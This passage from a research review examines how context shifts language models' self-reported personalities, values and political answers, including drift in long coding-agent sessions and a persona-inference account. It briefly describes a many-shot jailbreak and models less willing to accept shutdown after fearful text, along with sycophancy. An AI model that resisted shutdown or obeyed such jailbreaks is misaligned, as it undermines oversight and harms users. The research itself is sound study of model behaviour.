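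Huang and colleagues, however, found personality scores largely robust to changes in the questionnaire, according to *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) says they tested 2,500 combinations of instructions, question wording, language, answer labels and order. This finding is compatible with the less stable results if changes to individual answers mostly cancel out in the trait scores.

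### Why earlier answers can make later ones both steadier and different

Sandhan and colleagues tested how seeing its earlier answers affects a model. They gave seven models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, either asking each question in a fresh context or keeping all the previous questions and answers in view. They ran each version three times, varying one feature between runs but keeping the question order the same.

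The table shows how many questions received the same score in all three runs. The percentages are simple averages of the seven models' figures.

| What differed between the runs | Fresh context | Earlier answers in view | Models that became more consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of sampling | 64% | 71% | 5 of 7 |
| Wording of answer options | 45% | 63% | 6 of 7 |
| Order of answer options | 30% | 52% | 7 of 7 |
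| Instructions | 35% | 41% | 3 of 7 |
| Wording of questions | 53% | 66% | 5 of 7 |

GPT-4-Turbo answered each question three times in fresh contexts, with nothing varied and the software set to pick the most probable token. It gave the same score all three times on only 84% of the questions, so that setting doesn't guarantee noise-free scores.

Scores also changed when earlier answers stayed in the context. In Sandhan and colleagues' question-by-question comparison, every model answered some questions differently than it did in fresh contexts. The Big Five profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo changed most.

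These findings are compatible because answers can become more consistent while their average shifts. Suppose a model answers 2, 3 and 4 to three differently worded versions of a question, each asked alone. Now suppose it answers them with its earlier answers in view. It has already agreed strongly with ten statements, so it continues the pattern and answers 5, 5 and 5. The answers no longer vary, but their average has risen from 3 to 5.

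Sandhan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that earlier answers work as examples for the model to imitate. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with only the most recent question–answer pairs in its history, and the more pairs they kept, the closer its answers came to those it gave with the full history.

Imitation can also make a model less consistent. If a model copied its first answer throughout, its runs would agree perfectly as long as they all began with the same question and answer. But any change in question order or wording that altered the first answer would alter all the later ones too.

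This may help explain why Tosato and colleagues found that conversation history greatly increased variability in models below 50 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model in *CAPE*, also became less consistent in three of the five tests. In the four models above 50 billion parameters, Tosato and colleagues found that history reduced variability. They report p < 0.001, but their statistical test cannot give a p-value below 0.125 from four pairs. They must have applied it to individual questions instead of models, so the result is weak evidence about large models in general.

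Sandhan and colleagues tested more directly whether models imitate their earlier answers. The models normally chose option C, the neutral answer, for only two or three of the 120 questions. When the researchers changed every earlier answer in the history to C, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time. The altered history is artificial, but the results show how strongly a run of identical answers can affect the next one.

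The models may differ only in how readily they copy a pattern, so the evidence does not establish the researchers' conclusion that the GPT models partly rely on an intrinsic personality. The GPT models also shifted the most when the history was genuine, so a model's resistance to a false history is a poor guide to how far a genuine one will move it.

Question order also affected some models more than others. Grouping the questions by trait substantially changed the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, while the GPT models' profiles stayed much the same. When all the questions about a trait such as extraversion come in a row, an early answer can more easily influence the later ones.

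The scores became more consistent but only slightly more accurate. Sandhan and colleagues had the two GPT models play 32 fictional characters whose personalities human annotators had rated. When the models could see their earlier answers, the share of questions with three identical scores rose from about 35% to about 50%. The average error against the human ratings fell only from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo. Random answers had an error of 8.21.

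### Stable leanings across many roles

Some of the best evidence for stability comes from experiments that change the assigned persona. In *Language Models Show Stable Value Orientations Across Diverse Role-Plays* (2024), researchers gave models many randomly generated personas, looked at the overall trend of their answers, and found that the models' value orientations stayed consistent across personas. A later version of the work, *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee et al., 2026), reports that answers about harm avoidance and fairness in particular stayed skewed in one direction.

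This seems to contradict the low rank-order stability that Kovač and colleagues found, but the same behavior could produce both results. If a model makes nearly every character care about fairness, the overall trend will hardly change from one set of characters to the next. The characters will also differ only slightly, so a change of topic can easily reorder them. Lee et al. treat the inertia as a bias that may need correcting in applications that require balanced answers. Their experiments varied the role but not the conversation, so they don't show whether an ordinary chat would change the model's answers.

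Tang, Pan and colleagues conclude in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* that value rankings are not stable. They tested six kinds of prompt meant to transform a model's values, so their result is evidence about deliberate steering. Answers could still be stable across random roles or everyday topics.

*Stable Personas* (2026) also found that self-reports were steady. When models played assigned characters, their self-reported scores rose by no more than 0.2 points on average between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation. Over the same turns, however, observer ratings of the most pronounced characters fell by 2.7 to 4 points.

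### People vary with the situation too

Variation across contexts is not necessarily a fault. In personality psychology, Whole Trait Theory describes a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An extraverted person is talkative on average but may be quiet at a funeral and forceful in a negotiation. The average is fairly stable, and the variation around it follows from the person's goals, beliefs and feelings in each situation. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that scores varied widely when models repeated a test, and it also proposes treating a model's traits as distributions. But it argues that models lack the internal structure that keeps people stable.

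*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) applied Whole Trait Theory to language models with assigned personalities. The researchers gave a model a high or low level of one Big Five trait and placed it in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. Another language model rated its personality. The difference between high and low levels was clearest in small talk and the joint decision, and weaker in the dispute and the conversation with someone in distress.

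Results for word counts were more mixed. Extraverted agents used 3.4 more words per sentence than introverted ones in small talk, but only 1.5 more in the refund dispute. The gap in positive emotion words between agreeable and disagreeable agents was almost the same in all four settings. On both measures, the same group scored higher throughout, even where the size of the gap changed, as might happen with two people.

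Han and colleagues suggest that such variation may be flexibility rather than inconsistency. That is reasonable for negotiation, where a good negotiator should behave differently from a friend making small talk. It is less convincing for questionnaires, which are meant to measure what a respondent is like in general. An outgoing person who has just left a funeral would still normally describe herself as outgoing. Flexibility also does not explain a preference for whichever option comes second, because the order of the options is not a social situation to which a personality could adapt.

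## Do answers keep changing as a session gets longer?

Most of the contexts so far were short, such as a poem, a Wikipedia paragraph or a few messages about chess. A coding session can run to thousands of steps, and a research assistant may read most of a book before it answers a question. If every addition moves a model a little further, evaluators have to test after very long contexts to find the full shift. But a much shorter test would be enough if most of the shift comes with the first few messages.

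### Arguing, reading and research

Geng and colleagues had another model argue with the one they were testing about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries (requests that a model might refuse as harmful). They ran each with three random seeds. In a debate, two models defended opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other with a single technique, such as facts, appeals to empathy or the views of respected people.

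In the tasks without an opponent, the model answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading or researching one of fourteen texts, seven conservative and seven progressive. In the reading task, the model received up to 80,000 words of the text and summarized it. In the research task, it searched the web for material about the text and wrote a report.

The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed. The persuasion column gives the results for persuasion with facts.

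| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

Only the last two columns give much evidence about ordinary use. Research probably changed fewer answers than reading because the model received much less of each text. The research agents tended to collect short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons.

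The debate and persuasion figures also depend on how Geng and colleagues chose the questions. They picked safety queries that one model had accepted and another had refused, so that the models would have something to argue about. But this also favored queries that a model was about as likely to accept as to refuse, and those are the most likely to get a different answer when someone simply repeats them. The rates for typical questions would probably be lower than the reported 54.7% and 72.7%.

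### How many answers would have changed anyway?

Geng and colleagues don't report a noise floor, which is how often the models change their answers when asked twice with nothing in between. They test whether the share of changed answers is greater than zero, but random variation alone could produce a positive result.

The paper's results allow a rough estimate of how many of GPT-5's answers change through repetition alone. After the model researched five of the fourteen texts, none of its 51 answers had changed, and the average over all fourteen was 1.7%. Unless research made the model more consistent, repetition should change no more than about 2% of its answers. Reading therefore probably did affect GPT-5's answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the overall figure is 13.5% while the results for individual texts average 10.4%. For GPT-OSS-120B, 6.7% of answers changed after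 reading and 5.3% after research, so random variation could explain most of both.

The next table averages the reading results separately for the seven conservative and seven progressive texts. It also shows the average movement on the 0–100 agreement scale, where a positive number means movement against the model's initial stance.

| Model | Conservative texts: answers changed | Conservative texts: scale movement | Progressive texts: answers changed | Progressive texts: scale movement |
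|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | +6.1 | 5.6% | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.5% | +13.6 | 9.3% | +2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4% | +6.2 | 10.6% | +2.1 |
| Grok 4 | 34.2% | +37.4 | 20.2% | −0.2 |

Grok moved 37 points after conservative texts, which is far too much to be chance. After progressive texts, it changed a fifth of its yes-or-no positions, but its average score on the scale hardly moved. Some of those changes may have been random, and others may have cancelled out. Geng and colleagues point out that the models mostly started with progressive answers, which left less room for a progressive text to change them.

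### Do choices change along with stated positions?

The same study also measured behavior. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to use a tool to approve or deny entry to an applicant with no documents. Another model judged what position the choice implied, and counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. This is a loose measure of political attitude, because a model could deny entry just because the documents were missing.

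The share of choices a model changes seems to be a noisy measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23% and 33% of its choices after each of the fourteen texts, which ranged from Machiavelli to a speech by Bernie Sanders. After research, which gave it much less text to read, it changed between 18% and 32%. The rate barely depended on what or how much the model read, so much of it looks like noise. Grok, however, changed between 59% and 70% of its choices after four of the conservative texts, and no more than 23% after any progressive text. Its stated positions also shifted most after conservative texts.

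### Does more text cause more change?

Geng and colleagues repeated the persuasion measurement after 2 to 10 rounds. The stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed early in the conversation and then stabilized, while their choices of action kept changing.

The pattern was different for reading, which the researchers tested with texts cut to 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. With conservative texts, longer extracts generally changed more answers. With progressive texts, a shift usually appeared early or not at all. But they tested only two texts of each kind, all selected from those that had already produced visible changes. A longer extract from a political book also contains more arguments, so the result is not evidence that length matters by itself.

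They then tested whether a few relevant sentences caused the shift. For each of ten survey topics, they used a measure of semantic similarity to find the sentences in a text closest to the topic. They masked 10 to 200 of these sentences in one version of the text and kept only these sentences in another.

With three conservative texts, Grok changed its position in 90% of the 30 cases, both with no masking and with 200 relevant sentences masked. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information on the topic. However, the 10 most relevant sentences alone changed 77% of Grok's positions, and the 50 most relevant changed 90%. A simpler explanation is that similar points recur throughout a conservative book, so either a few dozen sentences or the rest of the book can be enough to change Grok's position. DeepSeek's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7% with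 200 sentences masked, but that is a drop from five changed positions to two. The test also did not include a control with an unrelated book of the same length.

### Questioning a copy of a coding session

The coding sessions that Ding and colleagues collected are better evidence about everyday use because they were real work, and no one wrote them to change a model's answers. The 57 sessions came from 29 volunteers using two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. These agents read files, run commands and edit code with little user input, so one session can contain thousands of steps.

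Asking a model about its favorite language could affect the rest of the session. To avoid this, the researchers copied the conversation up to a chosen point, asked one question in the copy, and then discarded the copy. This let them question a model at many points without any question influencing the next.

The study used 25 probes and based its main results on the five about coding. These asked what the model's favorite programming language was, whether it had ever debugged a really frustrating problem, what code it found most beautiful, whether it got tired of helping with bugs, and what it would redesign about itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 without being told which context had come before it. An answer got 3 if it disclaimed personal preferences, as AI assistants usually do, and 0 if it simply stated a favorite.

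The drift gap is the average difference between the scores after filler and the scores after the real session:

Δ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − Rᵢ)

Here n is the number of probes, Fᵢ is the score on probe i after filler, and Rᵢ is the score after the real session. If a model scores 3 after filler and 1 after the real session on one probe, and 2 after both on another, the gap is 1. A positive gap means that the real session moved the model further from its default manner than the filler did.

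### How large the gap was

To compare models, Ding and colleagues gave 23 models from ten organizations the same Claude Code session, which had 9,643 steps. For 22 of the models, they averaged the gap over twelve points in the session. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
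| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | +0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Llama 3.3 and Opus 4.1 both have a gap near zero, but for different reasons. Llama kept disclaiming preferences after both the filler and the real session. Opus 4.1 already expressed preferences freely after the filler, so the real session had little room to lower its score. This floor effect may explain much of the missing drift in Opus 4.1, which Ding and colleagues call the most pressing open question from their comparison.

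The comparison is also limited because all 23 models continued one session that a Claude model had produced, so the other companies' models may partly have been imitating Claude's style. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test how any of the 23 models drifts in its own sessions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was also 0.37 in a manuscript-writing session and 0.62 in a document-work session, so the effect is not limited to coding, at least in that model.

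Each model also answered each probe only once at each point, which makes results for a single point unreliable. In a check on DeepSeek V3, the gap was −1.00 under both judge models with five answers per context, but +0.44 under one judge and +0.54 under the other with 125 answers per context. The averages over twelve points are more reliable because each combines 60 answers per context.

The two judges, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, often gave the same answer different scores. Their scores matched on 61% of the 190 answers they both scored and were within one point of each other on 94%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42. Even so, the average gap across these models was 0.32 with either judge.

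Disagreement between judges mattered more when the gap was small. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5. The averages of five judges ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, and combining Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT judge gave 0.025, indistinguishable from zero. The study therefore doesn't establish that Sonnet 5 drifts. However, all the judges found larger gaps for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which shows that models differ.

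Newer models are not consistently more stable. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures come from the main judge only.

### What in the session causes the shift?

The gap was largest for the coding questions and for questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?", and it was small for questions such as "Who are you?" The models still said that they were AI systems but became more likely to claim tastes and experiences. Factual questions, such as the capital of France, showed no gap in 21 of 22 models. These questions are a limited control, because a correct one-word answer leaves little room for a persona to appear.

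The particular history of a session seems to matter little. Shuffling the real session or replacing it with an unrelated one changed the scores by less than 0.02 points. Any text of this general kind can change a model's manner in the same way, even without a coherent story to follow.

Meaningless filler also appears to have a large effect. In one comparison, real sessions differed from filler by 0.20 and from a fresh chat by 0.68. If both figures come from the same sessions, filler alone accounts for about 0.48 points, or 70% of the difference between a fresh chat and a real session. The standard drift gap excludes this effect by design, so it measures the effect of content well but understates the change a user would notice between a new chat and a long session.

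The same model drifted about twice as much in Claude Code sessions as in Codex CLI sessions. The volunteers chose which agent to use and for what work, so the difference could come from the tasks as much as from the software.

### When does the shift appear?

To find when the shift starts, Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at eight early steps in the session, collecting 25 answers per context at each step. A step is one message from the user or the agent.

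| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.68 | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| 5 | +0.44 | +0.04 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | +0.64 | +0.68 | +0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | +0.72 | +0.76 | +0.92 | +0.12 |
| 1,500 | +0.84 | +0.60 | +0.80 | −0.12 |

The three models that shifted did so mostly by step 25. Sonnet 4.5 had a large gap after a single message. The confidence intervals extend about 0.4 points either way, so a slow rise after the initial jump is still possible, but the results look very different from steady growth over 1,500 steps.

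The 57 sessions show the same pattern on a larger scale. For Sonnet 5, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through each session. On average, it was 0.04 points smaller in the last third of the session than in the first third. No session showed a clear upward trend.

In this larger experiment, however, the model normally saw a fixed-size window of the session, not the whole transcript, so later checkpoints gave it different text but no more of it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with complete transcripts. The gap changed by only 0.01 between the start and the end, but the confidence interval ran from −0.17 to +0.18, so the test could have missed a change as large as Sonnet 5's entire average gap.

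When a transcript becomes too long, the agent's software compacts it by replacing the earlier part with a summary. This removes much of the text that displaced the default persona, but it barely brought that persona back. Across 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the gap fell by an average of only 0.03 points, within the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no effect. This fits the results for shuffled and unrelated sessions, because a summary of coding work followed by more coding work is still the same general kind of text.

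### Does the shift affect the work?

A model that names Python as its favorite language does no obvious harm, so Ding and colleagues also asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, and checked the replies with a simple program. The four Claude models in the 23-model comparison followed this instruction 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler, and their replies were much longer. Most models from other companies still followed the format, but some of them also wrote far more than after filler.

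A persona shift probably doesn't fully explain why the answers change. Opus 4.1 showed no drift on the coding questions, but its replies to the command request were typically almost eight times as long after the real session as after filler. The model may have been continuing the style of the earlier text.

The effect also depended on how exact the instruction was. Sonnet 4.6 reliably followed instructions to give a one-word answer or an exact string of data, but wrote almost 14 times as much when the instruction was looser. Newer models often followed strict formats perfectly even after a long session.

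Earlier text can help with coding itself. The researchers stopped one session at 25 points and asked three models to make the next tool call. The details of their calls were closer to the original agent's after the real session than after an equally long session on another task. With Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was 0.32 when the task stayed the same and 0.02 when it changed, on a scale where 1 is the best score. It probably came from task information in the transcript, such as file names and error messages, rather than from drift. The advantage shrank when the researchers counted invalid tool calls as failures, and remained statistically significant in only one of the three models. In a small test on four unrelated tasks, the real session made no consistent difference to performance.

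### A reminder that brings back the assistant's manner

Ding and colleagues also tested whether inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor, could reverse the drift. The anchor is a reminder that the model is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user, followed by an example of a correctly formatted command.

A higher score after an anchor could come from the interruption itself, so the experiment included placebo exchanges that had the same structure but didn't mention identity. The table shows Sonnet 5's average scores on the coding questions in ten sessions.

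| Text inserted | Score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, given before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and nearly half of the anchor's improvement. A brief exchange about converting kilometers to meters made the model answer more like an assistant, which is further evidence that a model's manner depends on recent text. The rest of the improvement came from the anchor's content, but stating the same instructions twice worked at least as well.

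The anchor made Opus 4.1 much more reserved than it had been without a real session (it scored 2.77 after the anchor and 0.88 after filler), so it did not restore the model's default persona. The reminder tells a model to deny having preferences, and most of the probes then ask about preferences and experiences, so a high score mainly shows that the model followed the instruction.

Sonnet 5 still scored near the top of the scale about 100 messages after the anchor, while the effect of a reminder about the session's original goal faded. On four demanding formatting tasks, however, the anchor did no better than a placebo. Sonnet 5 produced the correct format in 82.1% of cases with nothing inserted, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the placebo. This experiment had no filler condition, so it can't show how many of the errors the long session caused.

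### Assigned personas fade more slowly

The experiments on assigned personas give the best evidence for gradual change. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared dialogues in which the user interviewed the character, for instance about its favorite book, with dialogues in which the user asked for everyday help, such as a travel plan. They then cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no dialogue to more than 100 rounds, and asked the model their test questions at each point.

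Whether the user interviewed the character or asked for everyday help, the models gradually lost the character's style and knowledge and more often mentioned being a language model. This happened faster with requests for everyday help, such as a travel plan, which call for the kind of answer an assistant would give and don't keep returning to the character as interview questions do. Larger models stayed in character better, but they also got worse at it over time.

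The researchers also searched for combinations of words that distinguished a character's answers from the same model's answers with no character assigned. The number of these combinations fell by 41% between the start and the end of the dialogues. Sometimes the model's behavior also reversed. A Gemma model playing the character Mary Sibley at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but refused the same harmless request after 102 rounds.

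These dialogues were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats, so few users would reach the later stages. The test points were about eleven rounds apart, too far apart to show how much of the fading happened in the first few exchanges. Length alone caused some of the changes, since models with no assigned character also became worse at following general instructions in the later rounds of the dialogues about everyday tasks.

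In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) found a similar return to default preferences in conversations of only ten turns. They pushed three models towards one of two competing values, such as security or self-direction, while a simulated user pushed in the same or the opposite direction. After each turn, a classifier estimated the values from the model's internal activity, so the results concern internal representations, not stated attitudes.

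In conversations without steering, the models tended to favor self-direction over security and universalism over power. When a system prompt told the two Llama models to favor security or power instead, they moved back toward self-direction or universalism, respectively, by 0.9 to 1.6 points on a standardized scale between the first and last turns. This happened even when the simulated user supported the system prompt. The results for Qwen were more mixed.

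As conversations without steering went on, the models moved further towards the value they already favored in four of six combinations of model and value pair. They moved away from it in one combination and hardly moved in the other. Liscio and colleagues calculated this movement from only the first and last turns, so we can't tell whether the change was sudden or gradual. They do report, however, that early effects of steering often faded or reversed within a few turns.

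These results suggest that ordinary work moves a model away from its default persona mostly at the start of a session, while an assigned persona fades over many rounds. This difference makes sense if recent text matters more than the total amount. A coding session is recognizable after a few messages, and the next thousand steps are more of the same. Lu and colleagues found that a model's closeness to its default depends mainly on the latest user message, which fits this explanation. But an assigned persona depends on an instruction that stays the same while the text after it keeps growing.

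Long political texts are the main exception, because each chapter can add new arguments. The evidence for an early shift comes largely from questions about a model's tastes and experiences, in sessions where the kind of work stayed much the same. If a user moved from debugging to a personal crisis at step 2,000, a second shift could happen as quickly as the first.

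## Why might a harmless context change a model's answers?

If one message about code can shift a model's answers, something besides a slow build-up of arguments must be part of the cause. The best-developed explanation is that a model infers from its context what kind of speaker it should be, then answers as that speaker. On this account, a poem with a frightened narrator makes a frightened speaker more likely, and such a speaker would prefer not to be shut down. Several simpler explanations fit many of the same results.

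### From many biases to many characters

An early version of the idea came from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argued that GPT-3 had many political biases instead of one, and that the text before a question determined which one appeared. They wrote short first-person backstories for real participants in American surveys, then had GPT-3 continue each one by answering the questions the participants had answered. When the backstory described a young, white, conservative man, GPT-3 listed "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist" as words for Democrats. Human judges thought a person had written 61.2% of GPT-3's word lists and 61.7% of the lists that people had written.

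A backstory explicitly states who is speaking, so the result is good evidence that GPT-3 could answer in the role of many kinds of people, but not that a harmless poem makes it switch between them.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, extended the idea to ordinary conversation. A chatbot's opening instructions only outline a role, and later messages add to it or override it, so a user can change the role without meaning to. They suggest that the model maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far and never settles on one. They take this idea from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who described language models as simulators.

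Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an analogy. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes/no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it had never chosen one. Shanahan and colleagues offer this as a way to describe behavior and take no position on whether anything inside the model represents a character.

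*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* uses the broader word "perspective", because a log file, or a program that thousands of people wrote, has no single character behind it. ChatGPT scored lower on benevolence, universalism and self-direction when the researchers presented questions inside C++ code instead of a chat, and it is hard to attribute that change to a particular character.

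A 2026 account from Anthropic, by Marks and colleagues, adds the role of post-training. They argue that pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, and post-training then gives more weight to versions of the assistant that would have produced the approved replies. This still leaves a range of possible assistants, which each conversation narrows further. For example, some jailbreaks put many examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests before the real request. Marks and colleagues interpret these examples as overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant obeys everything.

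### The explanation as a calculation

Argyle and colleagues calculate the probability of a vote by taking the probability of that vote given each backstory, multiplying it by the probability of the backstory, and adding up the results. The same formula works for a conversation:

P(y | x, c) = Σₖ P(k | c) · P(y | k, x)

Here y is the answer, x the question, c the context and k a persona. The context changes the weight of each persona by Bayes' rule, where P(k) is the persona's weight before the context and P(c | k) is how likely that persona makes the context:

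P(k | c) ∝ P(k) · P(c | k)

Suppose a model has two personas: a reserved one with a weight of 0.95 that accepts being shut down 90% of the time, and a dramatic one with a weight of 0.05 that accepts 30% of the time. The model accepts with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.87. Now a fearful poem appears in the context, and it is ten times more likely under the dramatic persona. The ratio of the weights changes from 95:5 to 95:50, which gives the dramatic persona about 0.34 of the total. The model's probability of accepting falls to 0.69, even though each persona's acceptance rate is unchanged.

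The next table adds more poems to the example, each independent evidence of the same strength. The last column shows a model whose post-training cut the dramatic persona's initial weight to 0.001.

| Fearful poems in context | Acceptance, dramatic persona starts at 0.05 | Acceptance, dramatic persona starts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

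The first model shifts early and levels off near 0.30, because more evidence can't make the dramatic persona itself more dramatic. The second model looks stable when tested with only one poem.

The formula makes a substantive claim only because its last term leaves out c, the context. If the answer could also depend directly on the context, the equation would be true of any model and any way of sorting speakers, so it would predict nothing. Leaving c out implies that the poem has no further influence once we know the persona. This can't be strictly true, since a model can learn facts from a document. The disagreement is about how much of a given shift comes from the weights on the personas.

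### What should follow if it is right

Unrelated traits should shift together, because the same change in the personas' weights affects them all. Suppose the reserved persona agrees with "I worry a lot" 10% of the time and the dramatic one 80% of the time. The poem that cut acceptance of shutdown from 0.87 to 0.69 should then raise agreement with this statement from 0.14 to 0.34, although the poem mentions neither shutdown nor worry.

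Content should affect the model's answers even when it carries no information about the question, because a text can reveal a kind of speaker without mentioning politics or shutdown. Length alone should have no effect, because a text that every persona is equally likely to produce doesn't change the weight on each persona.

A model that made these inferences perfectly would show context variability after writing its own poems but no directional shift, unless the request itself favored one persona. Suppose the reserved persona would write a fearful poem 5% of the time and the dramatic one 50% of the time, which gives the tenfold ratio above. The model as a whole then writes a fearful poem about 7% of the time. Acceptance falls to 0.69 after a fearful poem and rises to 0.88 after a calm one, but the average over all the poems the model might write is still 0.87.

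A user's request can also explain why a model wrote something. Marks and colleagues note that a model trained to write insecure code can become malicious in general, but not if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. Obeying a request is poor evidence of malice. By the same reasoning, a fearful poem should shift a model less if the user asked for fear than if the model chose the subject.

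### Six other explanations

Each of these could produce a changed answer without any change of character.

| Explanation | Which answers should change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Those on which the context offers facts or arguments | A shift after text that has no bearing on the question |
| Copying | Those that can repeat recent words, formats or patterns of answers | A shift in answers that share none of these with the context |
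| Pleasing the user | Those on which the user's wishes are apparent | A shift when the user has revealed nothing |
| Change of register | Tone and vocabulary, but not positions | Different choices in plain multiple-choice questions |
| Fading instructions | Those that an earlier instruction governed, more so as text accumulates | An immediate shift with no instruction to fade |
| Questionnaire artefacts | Those sensitive to option order, wording or a tendency to agree | The same shift in reversed statements and free text |

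New information is a plausible explanation for why political books moved Grok's opinions, since the masking test could not separate the effect of a book's arguments from that of its general outlook. But new information can't explain why a paragraph about a sink changes a political score.

Sycophancy is hard to rule out as a cause, even when the context contains no opinions. The title of *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) suggests that it can increase with what a model knows about the user. That study looked at political explanations that mirror the user's perspective. A model could infer from a paragraph about gospel music, for example, that the user is religious and answer accordingly. Text about sinks or bottles is better test material because it suggests little about the user.

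Fading instructions could explain why models gradually stopped playing fictional characters over a hundred rounds, but not why a model with no special instructions changed its answer after one poem.

Artefacts explain only some of the instability. In the superposition study, the researchers asked every question separately and repeated each questionnaire with 50 random orders of the answer options. The topic of conversation still shifted ChatGPT's scores on all ten personal values, and on all six cultural values in a second questionnaire. For instance, ChatGPT scored higher on indulgence after a chat about jokes than after one about grammar. Option order can't explain these shifts, although shuffling the options might not remove a general tendency to give higher ratings.

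Copying explains formatting effects well, such as a model ignoring an instruction to reply with a bare command after reading thousands of lines of coding transcript. It also explains why some models picked the neutral option after a long run of neutral answers. It explains less well why text-davinci-001 scored higher on neuroticism and lower on conscientiousness after reading satire, because those questions shared little wording with the satirical pieces. The persona explanation predicts that such traits will shift together, although the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards.

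Other findings are harder to reconcile with the persona explanation. Meaningless filler seemed to produce much of the difference between a fresh chat and a long coding session, although nonsense should not favor any character. One could reply that nobody pastes pages of nonsense into a chat with a normal assistant, so the filler is a clue about which character the model should play, but then almost any text is a clue and no result could contradict the prediction about length.

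The prediction about a model's own writing has a mixed record too. In the 2023 experiment, text-davinci-003 moved towards deontology after all four kinds of its own writing. If the model was inferring a persona, the requests must have caused the movement, or the inference was biased. (The researchers also sampled the texts with less randomness than normal, which upsets the exact balance.)

Assigned characters raise a similar problem for the idea that a model infers its persona from context. After fifty rounds of answering as HAL 9000, a model has fifty replies as evidence that it is HAL, so the character should get stronger. In practice it fades, even when the user keeps addressing HAL. The model could still be inferring its persona but giving far too little weight to old evidence, though that requires an extra assumption.

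### Nonsense questions that carry a character

In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Feng and Radmard (2025) tested whether a character could pass from one conversation to another through only yes/no answers to absurd questions. This design excludes almost all new information.

In the first conversation, the researchers prompted the model either to behave well or to give bad advice in one area, such as medicine, finance or sport. After it had answered some questions in that area, they asked it things like "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" and recorded how strongly it leaned towards yes or no. These leanings differed enough between the two personas to reveal which one was active.

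They then selected the questions that separated the personas best and gave each the answer that was relatively more typical of one persona. These questions and answers became the context for a new conversation, which contained no persona prompt or advice. For comparison, they used the same questions in the same order with random answers.

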